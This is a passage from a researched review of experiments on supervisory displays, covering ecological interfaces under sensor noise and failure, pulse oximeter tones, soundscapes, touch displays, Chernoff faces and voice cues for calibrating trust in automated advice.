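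In the two terrain experiments, people planned routes that would keep them hidden and judged how well concealed a route was. Before and after the task, they recorded which kind of display they thought would work best for them. Most expected to need more realism than they did. People with high spatial ability corrected their expectations just by doing the task, while those with low spatial ability needed explicit feedback about their results.

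This affects how far to trust an experienced operator's display preferences. Experience helps only if operators find out when they were wrong. A route planner in an experiment finds out within minutes, but a control room operator may wait years for a fault that reveals a bad display.

Smallman and St. John acknowledge that users have a reasonable motive for wanting realism. Users may fear that a designer who simplifies a display will leave out something they need. A test of identifying aircraft cannot show whether this fear is justified, because the experimenter already knows which information the task needs. But preference and performance do not always conflict. Smallman and St. John also tested caricatured icons of the kind they recommend, and report that these did extremely well on both.

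### Noise and missing sensors

All these displays depend on accurate data. Vicente and Rasmussen worried that operators might keep trusting an ecological display when its sensors were faulty. A display that shows how readings ought to fit together should make a false reading easier to notice. But operators can easily mistake a vivid picture of the plant for its actual state, and so may not think to question it.

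*Ecological interface design and sensor noise* (St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente, 2013) tested the effect of sensor noise, which is random error in the readings. Participants used DURESS III, a later version of the simulated pair of reservoirs, while selected sensors gradually became noisier. Some had an ecological display and others had one indicator for each sensor.

There was good reason to expect trouble. If two flow readings each vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 litres a second, the difference between them varies by

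√(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 litres a second

A line showing the difference between the flows should therefore be less steady than either flow reading. Even so, people with the ecological display reached their targets faster at every level of noise. Their control was also steadier, with fewer and shorter swings around the target. St-Cyr and colleagues suggest that a display covering several levels of the abstraction hierarchy may still be correct at one level when a constraint fails at another.

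Noise is a fairly benign fault, though, because random errors tend to cancel out over time and an operator can see a reading jitter. The result suggests that operators can control a plant with mediocre sensors, but it does not show that they would notice a stuck float.

In *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (1999), Reising studied how sensor failures and sensor location affected people running a simulated pasteurizer with either an ecological display or a conventional mimic. Sensor failures did not harm people's ability to hold the process steady with either display. The ecological display's higher-level information appeared to help diagnosis when dedicated sensors measured the quantities behind it. When the display calculated those quantities from sensors farther away, people could still detect faults and reason about them in general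 terms, but their diagnoses became less accurate. Reising found neither display superior when averaging over diagnosis and control, so Bennett and Flach's description, "remarkably successful", seems a little too general.

The leaking tank suggests how a calculated value could have this effect. With meters on both pipes, reading 6 and 4 litres a second, the leak is exposed because the tank gains only 1 instead of 2. Now suppose the plant has no outlet meter, so the software works out the outflow from the other readings:

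calculated outflow = inflow − change in volume = 6 − 1 = 5 litres a second

The display now shows an inflow of 6 and an outflow of 5, which match the tank's actual gain of 1. The display is consistent because it counts the leak as outflow. It would be consistent for *any* leak, because the software calculated the missing outflow by assuming that the balance held. An operator who remembers that the outlet should pass only 4 might notice something odd, but would then inspect the outlet valve, which is working.

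Reising and Sanderson (2004) later compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram, testing each with a full set of sensors and with a bare minimum. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set of sensors. But removing sensors worsened performance much more with the ecological display than with the conventional diagram. With minimal sensors, people did slightly worse with the ecological display, although the difference was not statistically significant.

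Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues cite this experiment among several that, in their view, disprove the worry about bad data. Only the results with full instrumentation support them, because the display's advantage disappeared when the plant lacked the sensors that the display needs. Their more careful claim is that ecological displays are not vulnerable by default, and that much depends on how completely the display represents the abstraction hierarchy. A plant owner who adds a new display to old instruments may therefore spend more on sensors than on the display.

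### A sensor that reports the wrong position

In Bijsterbosch's own experiment, a false reading made a dangerous course look safe. Air traffic controllers normally see aircraft as symbols on a radar screen. The experimental display added wedges, like those in van Paassen and colleagues' display for pilots, to mark the unsafe speeds and headings for a chosen aircraft. The symbols were placed using radar, while the wedges used the position that each aircraft broadcasts through a system called ADS-B.

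Field studies have found errors of up to 7.5 nautical miles in these broadcasts, so Bijsterbosch gave one aircraft an error of that size. The aircraft's symbol stayed in the right place, but its wedge moved, opening a gap beside the next wedge. The gap looked like a safe course, but an aircraft steered into it would eventually come within 5 miles of the one with the faulty broadcast.

Sixteen students and researchers from the aerospace faculty took part. Software recommended a change of course for aircraft in conflict, and participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject the advice before the software carried it out. When a broadcast was faulty, three of the four recommendations in a session relied on the false gap and were wrong. All participants had the wedge diagram, and half could also point at an aircraft to highlight its wedge, or click on a wedge to find the aircraft that caused it.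 These links made it easier to check the wedges against the radar symbols.

Participants who had the links were significantly more likely to name the aircraft with the faulty broadcast, in both orderly (p = 0.027) and disorderly traffic (p = 0.022). Those without the links often sensed that something was wrong but had more difficulty saying which aircraft was responsible. When a fault was present, participants as a whole agreed less with the advice, took longer to respond to it and reported a higher workload.

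Many of them still accepted the wrong advice. Each group of eight received 24 wrong recommendations in a faulty session. The group with links rejected more of these, but the difference was not significant. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it is weak evidence that the links didn't improve decisions. It is better evidence that suspicion alone is not enough to make people reject wrong advice. Some participants had too little time to work out an alternative, and some rejected good advice because they preferred their own solution or disliked taking advice from a machine.

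Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues add that the links seemed to encourage people to take over from the automation whether or not there was a fault. In signal detection terms, that would be a change in the cut-off for accepting advice and not necessarily a higher d′.

The experiment also gave people a fair chance of seeing the error. A sideways error of 7.5 miles turns the wedge by about 27 degrees when the other aircraft is 15 miles away, but by only about 9 degrees at 50 miles. Bijsterbosch had found that distant errors were almost impossible to see, so he kept the test conflicts closer. Nobody used a plain radar screen, so the results cannot show whether the wedges made people more or less likely to be fooled.

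Whether an ecological display exposes a bad sensor or hides it depends largely on whether the operator has a second, independent reading and uses it. Earlier work had found that operators have difficulty switching from their usual instruments to a backup. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) studied this problem with a simulated control panel in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*. They argue that training may be part of the cause, because it makes the use of one instrument automatic. Training that makes an operator very good at reading a display can thus also make them slow to look away from it when it fails.

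## Experiments with sound and touch

A screen helps only while somebody is looking at it. *Design and Evaluation of a New Auditory Display for the Pulse Oximeter* (Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues, 2019) cites research showing that anaesthetists look at the patient monitor for only about 5–30% of an operation. The pulse oximeter's beep lets them follow the patient's oxygen level and heart rate while they look elsewhere.

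### One beep for each heartbeat

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is fully loaded with oxygen. It beeps at every pulse it detects, so the rate of the beeps is the heart rate, and the pitch drops as saturation falls. According to Brown, Edworthy and Sneyd in *A comparison of linear and logarithmic auditory tones in pulse oximeters*, the Nellcor Corporation introduced the varying pitch in 1983. A later project to spread oximeters in Uganda, Vietnam, India and the Philippines listed such a tone among the features every oximeter should have.

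*Pulse Oximetry*, a review of pulse oximeter use around surgery, reports that anaesthetists in simulations detected low oxygen sooner and intervened earlier when the beep varied in pitch than when it stayed at one pitch. But this doesn't show how well they can judge a patient's oxygen level from the sound alone.

### Why pitch shows a change better than a level

Very few people have absolute pitch, the ability to identify a note on its own, but most can hear that one note is lower than the last. An anaesthetist who hears the pulse oximeter's tone fall therefore knows that the patient's oxygen saturation is falling, but one who arrives after saturation has settled at 85% hears a steady beep and has no earlier note to compare it with.

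Morris and Mohacsi (2005), in *How well can anaesthetists discriminate pulse oximeter tones?*, played five-second recordings from a Datex monitor to experienced anaesthetists and asked them to estimate the oxygen saturation. The median answer was 94% when the true value was 94%, 93% when it was 80%, and 89% when it was 70%. The error was largest at the lowest saturation, where it would make a patient seem much healthier than they were.

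The anaesthetists were not very good at judging changes either. Brown and colleagues report that when Morris and Mohacsi played pairs of recordings 20 points apart, the median estimate of the difference was 5 points. When the recordings were 2 points apart, only 70% of the answers about direction were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Part of the difficulty comes from how the monitor turns saturation into pitch. People hear the distance between two notes as a ratio of frequencies, but many oximeters add a fixed number of hertz for each step. The Datex tone is 620 hertz at 70% saturation and rises by 20 hertz for every 2 points, reaching 920 hertz at 100%. In semitones, the distance between neighbouring piano keys, a fall from 100% to 98% is

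12 × log₂(920 ÷ 900) ≈ 0.38 semitones

while a fall from 72% to 70% is

12 × log₂(640 ÷ 620) ≈ 0.55 semitones

The steps are smallest at the top of the scale, where a healthy patient's oxygen starts to fall and an early warning would be most useful.

Brown and colleagues tested a remedy, a scale that moves by one semitone for every 2 points. Forty anaesthetists judged single tones on this scale and on the Datex scale, which has fixed steps. Their average error was 1.6 points with the semitone scale and 2.4 with the Datex scale. But the semitone scale also covered 15 semitones, against about 7 for the Datex scale, so the improvement may have come from larger steps rather than equal ones.

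Brown and colleagues copied the tones that Morris and Mohacsi had used, but their listeners came closer to the true value at an oxygen saturation of 70%. The line that best fits their answers gives about 73% at that level, whereas the earlier listeners had said 89%. Brown and colleagues had first played the whole scale with the values on a screen, and they played the tone for 86% as a reference before each judgement. The reference let listeners judge how far the pitch had changed instead of judging its absolute level, which is much harder. A manufacturer could build a reference note into an oximeter, though it would add another sound to a noisy room.

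Switching between machines adds to the problem because different models use different pitches for the same saturation. Loeb, Brecknell and Sanderson surveyed 21 oximeters from eight brands in *The Sounds of Desaturation* and found that the pitch for 100% saturation ranged from 479 to 921 hertz, nearly an octave. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which one model played 844 hertz at 85% and another played 469 hertz at 99%, so an anaesthetist who went from one to the other would hear a higher note for the sicker patient.

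Even the heart rate is hard to judge when it changes. Riveros Perez, Jimenez and colleagues (2019), in *Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?*, played recordings to 60 anaesthetists, trainees and nurse anaesthetists in a quiet room. Their heart rate estimates were off by an average of about 6 beats a minute when the rate was steady and more than 21 when it was climbing. Their estimates of saturation were off by 1.6 points the first time they heard a healthy patient and by about 3.6 when oxygen and heart rate fell together. The difference for saturation is less clear, because one of the steady recordings also produced an average error of 3.1 points.

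### Adding tremolo and brightness

Paterson, Sanderson and their colleagues kept the varying pitch and added two qualities that people can recognise without remembering a reference pitch. When saturation is in the target range, between 100% and 97%, the beep is plain. Between 96% and 90% it has *tremolo*, a rapid wavering in loudness. At 89% and below it also has *brightness*, a sharper tone produced by extra harmonics. Listeners can therefore tell from the wavering alone that saturation is below the target.

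The group tested this tone in progressively harder conditions. In *The effectiveness of pulse oximetry sonification enhanced with tremolo and brightness* (Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues, 2016), 76 students listened in a quiet room with no other task, half to the standard tone and half to the enhanced one. In *Comparison of Standard and Enhanced Pulse Oximeter Auditory Displays of Oxygen Saturation* (Paterson and colleagues), anaesthetists and people with no clinical training heard both tones while checking sums and listening for words such as "blood" and "table" over recorded operating-theatre noise and pop songs. The last experiment, described in *Evaluation of an enhanced pulse oximeter auditory display* (Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020), took place in a simulated operating theatre. Anaesthetists supervised a junior colleague, played by an actor, through two airway operations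 while paperwork and interruptions distracted them.

| Experiment | Listeners | Moves into or out of the target range detected: standard, enhanced | Range correctly identified: standard, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room, 2016 (medians) | 76 students | 60%, 100% | 80%, 100% |
| Laboratory with noise and two other tasks, 2019 | 25 anaesthetists and 28 others | 57%, 87% | 76%, 86% |
| Simulated theatre, 2020 | 20 anaesthetists | 73.2%, 100.0% | 57.1%, 100.0% |

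Listeners in the noisy laboratory also noticed a change of range sooner with the enhanced tone, after 2.4 seconds on average compared with 8.7 for the standard tone. In the simulated theatre, the times were 3.3 and 27.4 seconds.

Small pitch steps in the standard tone do not explain these large differences. In the two later experiments, the tone rose in equal ratios from 150 hertz at 80% saturation to 950 hertz at 100%, or about 1.6 semitones per percentage point. That is at least five times the step on the Datex monitor, so real oximeters may serve anaesthetists worse than the standard tone did in these tests.

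The comparison also favoured the new tone because its tremolo begins exactly at the edge of the target range, which is the change that the experimenters asked people to report. With the standard tone, only a small step in pitch marked that edge, since its alarm sounded only at 89%. Part of the new tone's advantage may come from having a signal at the right threshold. A standard tone with a second alarm at 96% would have tested this, although Paterson and colleagues hope to avoid an extra alarm in every operation.

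In the simulated theatre, anaesthetists could see displays of all the vital signs but not the number for oxygen saturation. Paterson and colleagues sensibly hid the number, because people who could read it would not have revealed what they learned from the sound. The 24-second advantage is therefore over a standard tone used without the number. In an ordinary theatre, an anaesthetist who hears the standard tone's pitch fall can look up and read "94%", so the advantage should be smaller. How much smaller depends on how often a falling pitch makes people look, which the experiment could not measure. The anaesthetists also knew that the oxygen level would change and that they had to report it. The experiment measured how quickly they noticed a change, so it does not show whether they would treat a patient sooner.

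Hospitals would also need to set the ranges for each kind of patient, and listeners would need to know which ranges were in force. *Pulse Oximetry* suggests that a target above 88% may be appropriate for people with chronic lung disease. Such a patient could be doing well at 91%, yet the beep would waver through the whole operation. Clinicians try to keep newborns on extra oxygen between 90% and 95%, because the risk of blindness, organ damage and death rises if they stay outside that range. Hinckfuss, Sanderson and colleagues note in *Novel Pulse Oximetry Sonifications for Neonatal Oxygen Saturation Monitoring* that clinicians cannot accurately hear from the usual tone when a baby has left the range. Most listeners would take its highest pitch, at 100%, as a good sign, but for these babies it signals danger.

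The tones in these experiments always matched the simulated patient. With a real patient, an oximeter can misread the oxygen level, and looking at the number would not reveal the error because the tone and the number come from the same finger clip.

### Forests, factories and a supercomputer

The oximeter monitors one patient, but designers have also tried to give supervisors a sense of a whole factory or computer through a *soundscape*, a continuous background in which many events each have their own sound.

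Hildebrandt, Hermann and Rinderle-Ma (2016), in *Continuous Sonification Enhances Adequacy of Interactions in Peripheral Process Monitoring*, had eighteen participants solve simple sums as their main task while monitoring a simulated production process. Each participant used a visual display alone, the same display with sound alerts, and the same display with a continuous forest soundscape that followed events in the process. They monitored the process significantly better with the soundscape than in the other two conditions.

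The soundscape did not significantly affect their arithmetic, but 18 people are too few to rule out a modest drop in performance on the main task. The comparison with alerts suggests that people benefited from hearing the process continuously, not just from the addition of sound to a screen. A person who hears the process running normally may notice a change before it is large enough to set off an alert.

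Designers have to compromise between sounds that are easy to ignore and sounds that are easy to notice. In *A Perceptual Study of Sound Ecology in Peripheral Sonification*, people judged a set of natural sounds less intrusive than an earlier design and seemed to do better at their main task while the natural sounds played, but they detected the signals in them less accurately.

Gaver, Smith and O'Shea (1991), in *Effective sounds in complex systems*, built a simulated soft-drink bottling plant with nine connected machines, including a heater and a bottler, that made everyday sounds. Two operators ran the plant together from separate rooms, talking through a microphone. Each could see and control only half of the plant. With the sound on, they could also hear water boiling and bottles clanking in the half they could not see.

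*Using sonification* (Barrass and Kramer, 1999) reports that pairs produced more bottles and enjoyed the work more when they could hear the machines. Gaver and colleagues, who observed people working with and without sound, reported more cautiously that the sounds seemed to help people follow separate processes as one larger process and move between working apart and working together. The study is better evidence of how people used the sounds than of how much sound raises output. Each operator could not see half the factory, so sound supplied information that the screen did not. Operators who can already see everything may gain less.

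*Real-Time, EDM-Inspired Sonification of the Activity of a Supercomputer* (Alunno and Bientinesi, 2026) turns the activity of Kebnekaise, a Swedish supercomputer, into electronic dance music. It is the most elaborate recent soundscape, but nobody has shown that it works for listeners. The machine's 95 nodes, which are separate computers, are in ten groups, each with its own part in the music, such as the kick drum, the bass or a female voice. More running processes produce more hits in a part's rhythm, heavier use of memory makes its pitch climb across the pattern, and more outgoing data adds reverberation. New data arrive every 15 seconds, or 32 beats at a steady 128 beats a minute, and each part repeats its pattern until the next batch comes.

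Alunno and Bientinesi believe that the result is intelligible and engaging, but they report no test on listeners. They explain that they could not play everything at once because three values from each of 95 nodes, four times a minute, come to 1,140 values a minute, or 19 a second, which is more than anyone can tell apart. Instead, the program brings each part to the foreground for about 30 seconds in turn, while the others drop back or fall silent, and then plays all ten together. A full cycle takes about five and a half minutes, so a fault in one group could take several minutes to reach the foreground. Listeners can also choose which parts to hear, but they would need some reason to choose the group with the fault.

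The music can also hide a lasting change. The program compares the number of running processes with the highest number in a recent window. In the published recordings, that window holds eight batches, or two minutes. Suppose every node has been running 200 processes and half of the processes on each node crash. The rhythm thins out because 100 is half of the recent maximum. About two minutes later, the counts of 200 have left the window, 100 is the new maximum, and the rhythm is as full as it was before the crash. Alunno and Bientinesi chose a short window to magnify small variations, and they recommend a window of days or longer for conveying the general level of activity. A listener who doesn't know how long the window is could easily mistake a half-idle machine for a busy one.

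### How much a listener can take in

The supercomputer is an extreme case, but even much simpler designs are limited by how many sounds people can learn. Barrass and Kramer report that beginners can learn four to six symbolic sounds within minutes, while learning up to ten can take hours. With more than ten, some people never learn the whole set.

When sounds vary continuously, their qualities can interfere with one another. For example, a designer might represent temperature by the position of a peak in a note's spectrum and pressure by the sharpness of the note's onset. Both affect how bright the note sounds, so for some combinations a listener hears a change but can't tell which variable caused it. This error can occur even when the instrument is accurate and the operator is attentive.

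In *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG*, Hermann, Grautoff and colleagues (2025) turned heart traces into sound so that ambulance crews could hear signs of a heart attack. In a test, 44 medical students separated healthy traces from abnormal ones without a mistake in 660 judgements. Their accuracy fell to 82% when they also had to make finer distinctions, identifying which of two regions of the heart was affected and whether the attack was moderate or severe. The traces came from a training simulator, with a fixed heart rate and no electrical noise, so real patients' traces would probably be harder to classify.

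There is no fixed maximum number of variables, though. In a 1994 experiment by Fitch and Kramer, medical students managed a simulated operation better when they heard eight changing variables than when they saw them as graphs, or when they had both sound and graphs. This account of the result comes from Barrass and Kramer, so it is not independent of the experiment. Still, the result suggests that adding a second display may make performance worse, which is another reason to test the enhanced oximeter tone with the oxygen number visible.

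How well an auditory display works depends heavily on its design. In 1992, participants at a conference on auditory displays submitted designs meant to let listeners sort six-variable data into "gold" and "dirt". Using the same data, listeners did significantly better than chance with some designs and no better than chance with others.

### Noise, annoyance and practice

Paterson and colleagues cite average noise levels of 51–75 decibels in operating theatres, with peaks of up to 120. They also cite research in which anaesthetists became worse at telling oximeter tones apart as noise increased. Their own enhanced tone worked fairly well against recorded noise, speech and music, but a recording at a fixed volume does not reproduce a surgical drill starting just as a patient's oxygen level falls.

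Turning up the volume makes the sound more annoying, which leads people to switch it off. Paterson and colleagues describe this as typical in intensive care, where staff silence the varying tone to reduce noise and keep only the alarm. In their experiment with 100 non-clinicians and five displays, people who had only the alarm were slower and less accurate at detecting when oxygen left or re-entered the target range, and worse at identifying the range, than people who also had the standard tone.

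One of the five displays replaced the constant beeping with a short chirp every five seconds while oxygen was in the target range, and returned to the enhanced tone when oxygen left that range. People did better with this display than with the standard tone. The chirps also show that the display is working. If they stop and no tone follows, the listener knows that the display needs attention. With an alarm that is silent until something goes wrong, silence could mean that the patient is well or that the loudspeaker has failed.

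Air traffic controllers also had doubts about continuous sound. In *SonAir* (Elmquist, Bock and colleagues, 2023), controllers in a simulated remote tower heard a filtered noise for each nearby aircraft. The noise came from the aircraft's direction and rose in frequency with its height. The controllers found this partly useful but intrusive, and preferred a short sound signalling when and from where an aircraft entered the airspace. In earlier workshops, three experienced controllers had said such sounds would suit light or moderate workloads but could overload them in a crisis.

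This seems to conflict with the forest experiment, where a continuous soundscape worked better than alerts. The forest experiment measured performance, while the SonAir evaluation relied largely on controllers' accounts of their experience, which can be a poor guide. But a supervisor's dislike matters more for a sound than for a picture, because people can look away from an ugly screen but may only be able to escape an irritating sound by turning it off for everyone in the room.

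These experiments were too short to show what happens as people get used to a sound. The oximeter trials lasted 30 or 60 seconds each and the simulated operations lasted 20 minutes, but an anaesthetist may hear the tone for hours a day over a whole career. A tone that attracts attention at first could attract less after a year of use. Barrass and Kramer mention a musically interesting display that became irritating after many repetitions, and Elmquist and colleagues warn that heavy use of alarms can leave people effectively deaf to them.

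Long exposure does not seem to produce much skill either. In the noisy laboratory, anaesthetists were no better than people with no clinical training at any judgement of oxygen, even with the standard tone they heard at work. Riveros Perez and colleagues found that interns were the worst at estimating saturation, so experience may help a little, and they recommend training. The results from Brown and colleagues suggest that training should pair each tone with its value on the screen, as their experiment did. An anaesthetist at work often hears a tone without checking the number, and so never learns that a guess was wrong. Whether the benefit would last without a reference note is a separate question.

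### Vibration and force

Touch avoids some of the difficulties of sound. On many airliners, a motor shakes the pilot's control column when the wing is close to a stall, and some cars vibrate the steering wheel when the driver drifts out of a lane. The supervisor can feel a vibration in a noisy room, and it does not disturb the person in the next seat. But the supervisor has to be in contact with the device, and an engine or a rough road can mask the vibration. Skin also adapts to steady pressure, so people may stop noticing a constant display on the skin sooner than a changing one.

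A shaking column conveys a single message. Designers can add messages by varying the rhythm, strength or place of the vibration, but users then have to learn what each pattern means. Barrass and Kramer expect touch to be best for conveying where things are and letting people interact with them, and sound to be best for conveying patterns in time. That is a reason to combine the two, but the experiment with sound and graphs suggests that a combination may not work better.

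Unlike vibration, force can guide the operator's movement. When a steering wheel pulls gently to the left, the driver may follow before working out why. This saves time when the system is right. But if a sensor has mistaken a shadow for the edge of the road, the driver has to notice the error and resist the pull, with less time to judge than a light or a beep would have allowed. Tests of force displays should therefore measure how quickly people overcome false guidance as well as how quickly they respond to correct guidance.

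## Experiments with faces, voices and other affective displays

An anaesthetist has to learn what a wavering beep means, but people recognise a frown without training. Designers of affective displays hope to use that ability to let a supervisor notice doubtful output from a machine as easily as he would notice doubt in a colleague. Experiments give this approach some support. A tone of voice helped people a great deal when it carried information about the machine's errors, but random changes of tone and a humanlike picture did not.

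### Numbers drawn as faces

In 1973 the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed the best-known method of turning numbers into faces. He wanted to find groups of similar items in data with many measurements per item, so he had a computer draw each item as a cartoon face. Each measurement controlled one of up to 18 features, such as the length of the nose, the size of the eyes or the curve of the mouth. In a remark quoted in Futility Closet's *Chernoff's Faces* (2015), he called this an amusing reversal of artificial intelligence. Researchers in that field used machines to reduce faces to numbers, while he used one to draw numbers as faces for people to judge.

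The expression on a Chernoff face has no fixed meaning, because it depends on which measurement is assigned to which feature. If an engineer assigned coolant temperature to the mouth, the face could smile more broadly as the coolant approached boiling. A later version of the method has 20 features, so an engineer with 12 measurements can assign them in 20!/8!, or about 60 trillion, ways. Researchers have usually picked an assignment at random, although Chernoff and Rizvi showed in 1975 that the choice could well affect what people conclude from the faces.

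To find out which features people notice, De Soete and De Corte, in *On the Perceptual Salience of Features of Chernoff Faces*, varied 15 features of a face and asked 23 students to rate how similar the resulting faces were to a standard one. The curve of the mouth had the largest effect, and the height of the face and the lengths of the eyes and eyebrows also mattered. The slant of the eyes and the height of the eyebrows made little difference. A supervisor would therefore probably notice a change in whatever the mouth represented, but could miss an equally important change in a measurement assigned to the slant of the eyes.

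Features can also hide one another. For instance, the curve of a very short mouth is hard to see. De Soete and De Corte mention this dependence as a drawback of the method, but they designed their experiment to estimate each feature's effect separately, so it could not measure how features interact.

Comparisons of faces with other displays have given conflicting results. In a 1976 experiment by Jacob, Egeth and Bevan, people sorted data into groups better with faces than with numbers or polygons. But Lee, Reilly and Butavicius (2003), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Chernoff Faces, Star Glyphs, and Spatial Visualisations*, found that people answering questions about yes-or-no data were slow and inaccurate with faces. They were no better with star glyphs, which draw each variable as a line from a common centre. The results may differ because people can sort faces by overall resemblance, but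 to answer a question they may have to find the right feature and remember what it stands for.

Lee and colleagues also tested two maps that placed similar items close together, each using a different formula for similarity. People answered faster and more confidently with both maps, but their answers were accurate with only one. People using the faces also answered poorly, but they had low confidence in their answers.

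Another experiment tested whether people take in a face at a glance. Morris, Ebert and Rheingans, in *An Experimental Analysis of the Effectiveness of Features in Chernoff Faces*, showed 24 people between 5 and 50 faces at a time and asked whether one of them had a certain feature, such as small eyes or slanting eyebrows. When the faces appeared for 0.4 seconds, participants did no better than chance. With two seconds, they beat chance but did worse as the number of faces grew, which suggests that they were checking the faces one by one. Participants also found a particular whole face harder to spot than small eyes or slanting eyebrows alone, which casts some doubt on the idea that a face combines many measurements into one easily recognised picture.

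Morris and colleagues conclude that Chernoff faces may have no significant advantage over other small symbols, but they tested no other symbols, so their experiment cannot establish this. It does suggest that a supervisor with 50 machines would be unwise to rely on a quick look at 50 faces. Watching one face change over a shift is a different task, and is closer to one of the uses Chernoff tried. In that use, a person looked through a series of faces to find the point where their character changed.

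These faces have attracted more interest than their success warrants. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Studies on Data Glyphs*, by Fuchs, Isenberg and colleagues, covers 64 papers on symbols that encode several values at once. Faces appeared in 39% of the papers, more than any other design. The review also found that people did not always perform best with the designs they preferred, much as Smallman and St. John had found with realistic military displays.

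### Moods made from light and movement

An affective display can use light and movement instead of a face. In *Evaluation of a RGB-LED-based Emotion Display for Affective Agents*, Feldmaier, Marmat and colleagues (2016) put 47 coloured lights on a small two-wheeled robot and designed a light pattern and a driving style for each of four emotions. Twenty-three people watched the robot and rated its excitement and pleasure from 1 to 5.

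| Intended emotion | Lights | Movement | Excitement | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Fire in yellow, orange and red | Fast, with frequent turns | 4.23 | 2.36 |
| Happiness | Slowly turning rainbow | A pirouette | 3.64 | 3.63 |
| Fear | Purple, shifting from blue towards red | Looking left and right, then a dash home | 2.45 | 2.86 |
| Sadness | Circling blue rain cloud | Slow, with pauses | 1.50 | 2.86 |

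Viewers reliably rated anger and happiness as more excited than fear and sadness, but the differences in their ratings of pleasure were not statistically significant. On this evidence, a supervisor might learn from such a display that something intense was happening, but not whether it was good or bad.

Participants rated the fear pattern below the middle of the scale for excitement, even though the robot drove home at top speed. This would be a particular problem in a control room, where fear is an obvious choice for a warning. Feldmaier and colleagues always paired each light pattern with its own movement, so they could not tell which of the two had failed to convey alarm. They also note that blue suggests sadness in most Western countries but happiness in India, so people may need to learn what these displays mean.

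### A voice that sounds unsure

The most informative experiment on affective displays used a voice. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, recruited 98 undergraduates to identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope and analysed the results of 93. Each student saw 96 pictures and judged whether the ship was a warship or a merchant vessel and which of eight directions it was heading. Software named SAM gave spoken advice on both points, which the student could accept or replace with their own answer. The student then learned immediately whether the answer was right.

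SAM was right on half of the ships. It was always right in clear conditions, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Each time it was wrong, it got either the ship's type or its heading wrong, never both. Carter and colleagues told every student that SAM had difficulty in haze and even more in fog, especially with distant ships, but did not say how often it was right.

Each student saw one of two pictures of SAM. One was a humanoid robot, which 50 online workers had chosen from ten candidates as the most competent and trustworthy looking. The other was a single camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each student also heard one of three voices, all made from recordings of the same man:

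- The *monotone* voice read out the type and heading without inflection.
- The *meaningless* voice used a falling tone for one item and a rising, questioning tone for the other, at random.
- The *meaningful* voice used a falling tone for items that were right and a rising tone for an item that was wrong.

The main measure was d′, which here measures how well the students distinguished SAM's correct advice from its incorrect advice. The students also rated their confidence each time they accepted advice, and they answered questionnaires at the end.

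| Average result | Monotone | Meaningless tone | Meaningful tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 |
| Confidence in accepted advice, out of 7 | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.79 |
| Score on the trust questionnaire | 4.55 | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| Rating of how humanlike SAM was | 0.93 | 1.65 | 2.02 |

If a student made both kinds of error equally often, a d′ of 4.54 would mean accepting about 99% of the right advice and 1% of the wrong advice. A d′ of 2.16 would mean accepting 86% and 14%.

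The comparison between the two inflected voices is the best part of the design. Students found both more humanlike than the monotone, with little evidence of a difference between the two. But d′ was about the same with the randomly varying voice as with the monotone. The benefit therefore came from the information in the tone, not from sounding more human.

The result for appearance is weaker. Average d′ was 3.06 with the robot and 2.87 with the lens, and the analysis favoured no difference. But students rated the robot no more humanlike than the lens, so the pictures may not have created the contrast the experiment was meant to test. In a follow-up survey, 17 people who saw both pictures rated the robot as more humanlike. Carter and colleagues suggest that people need something to compare a picture with before the questionnaire can detect a difference. That may be right, but a supervisor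 normally sees only one version of a display, so a difference that appears only when people compare two versions may have little effect at work.

Earlier studies also suggest that adding a face has little effect. Carter and colleagues describe a review that combined 25 studies, published between 1996 and 2005, of software with humanlike faces. Having a face explained about 2% of the variation both in what people said about the software and in how they behaved with it. More realistic faces improved opinions slightly but made no difference to behaviour. In a later experiment, participants in an investment game preferred robots with more realistic faces but did not entrust more money to them.

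### Why scores for short blocks look lower

Carter and colleagues also compared students' performance on the first 16 ships and the last 16 to see whether they improved. With the meaningful tone, average d′ rose from 3.16 to 3.85. Both values are well below the overall average of 4.54, which is puzzling at first.

The paper does not explain the gap, but the way d′ works suggests a reason. A student who accepts all the right advice has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. Researchers therefore have to replace a perfect score with one slightly below perfect. A common method is to pretend that the person made half an error. Over the whole session, with 48 right and 48 wrong pieces of advice, the highest possible score would then be

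d′ = z(47.5 ÷ 48) − z(0.5 ÷ 48) ≈ 4.62

In a block with 8 right and 8 wrong pieces, it would be

d′ = z(7.5 ÷ 8) − z(0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 3.07

A student who never made a mistake would therefore get a lower score for a block than for the session. Carter and colleagues must have used a somewhat different correction, because their average for the last block is above 3.07. But any correction of this kind lowers the highest possible score when there are fewer trials, so it is safer to compare blocks only with other blocks.

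That comparison shows improvement with the meaningful tone, but it gives less support to the claim that *only* the meaningful tone let people learn. Students with the monotone voice went from 1.63 to 2.13, a rise of 0.50 compared with 0.69 for the meaningful tone. When Carter and colleagues analysed all the groups together, the data favoured a model in which performance changed over time in the same way with every voice. They found the difference by testing each group separately, which can make one rise look real and another look like chance even when the two are similar.

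### Trust as the ability to predict errors

Carter and colleagues designed the experiment to test their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model. In this model, a person uses their understanding of the system to predict how it will perform in the present conditions, then sees how it actually performs. A correct prediction raises their confidence in later predictions, and a wrong one lowers it. Either way, the person understands the system better, and with practice the reliability they expect moves closer to the actual reliability.

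In the model, predictability matters more than reliability. A rare failure without warning can make a person lose trust in a system, but people can learn to expect failures that always happen in fog. A face or voice will therefore improve calibration only if it gives people information they can use to predict failures. A friendly appearance may raise expectations at first, but experience should soon correct them. Consistent with this prediction, novices in one earlier study trusted robots with humanlike head movements more than robots without them, until they understood what the robots could do.

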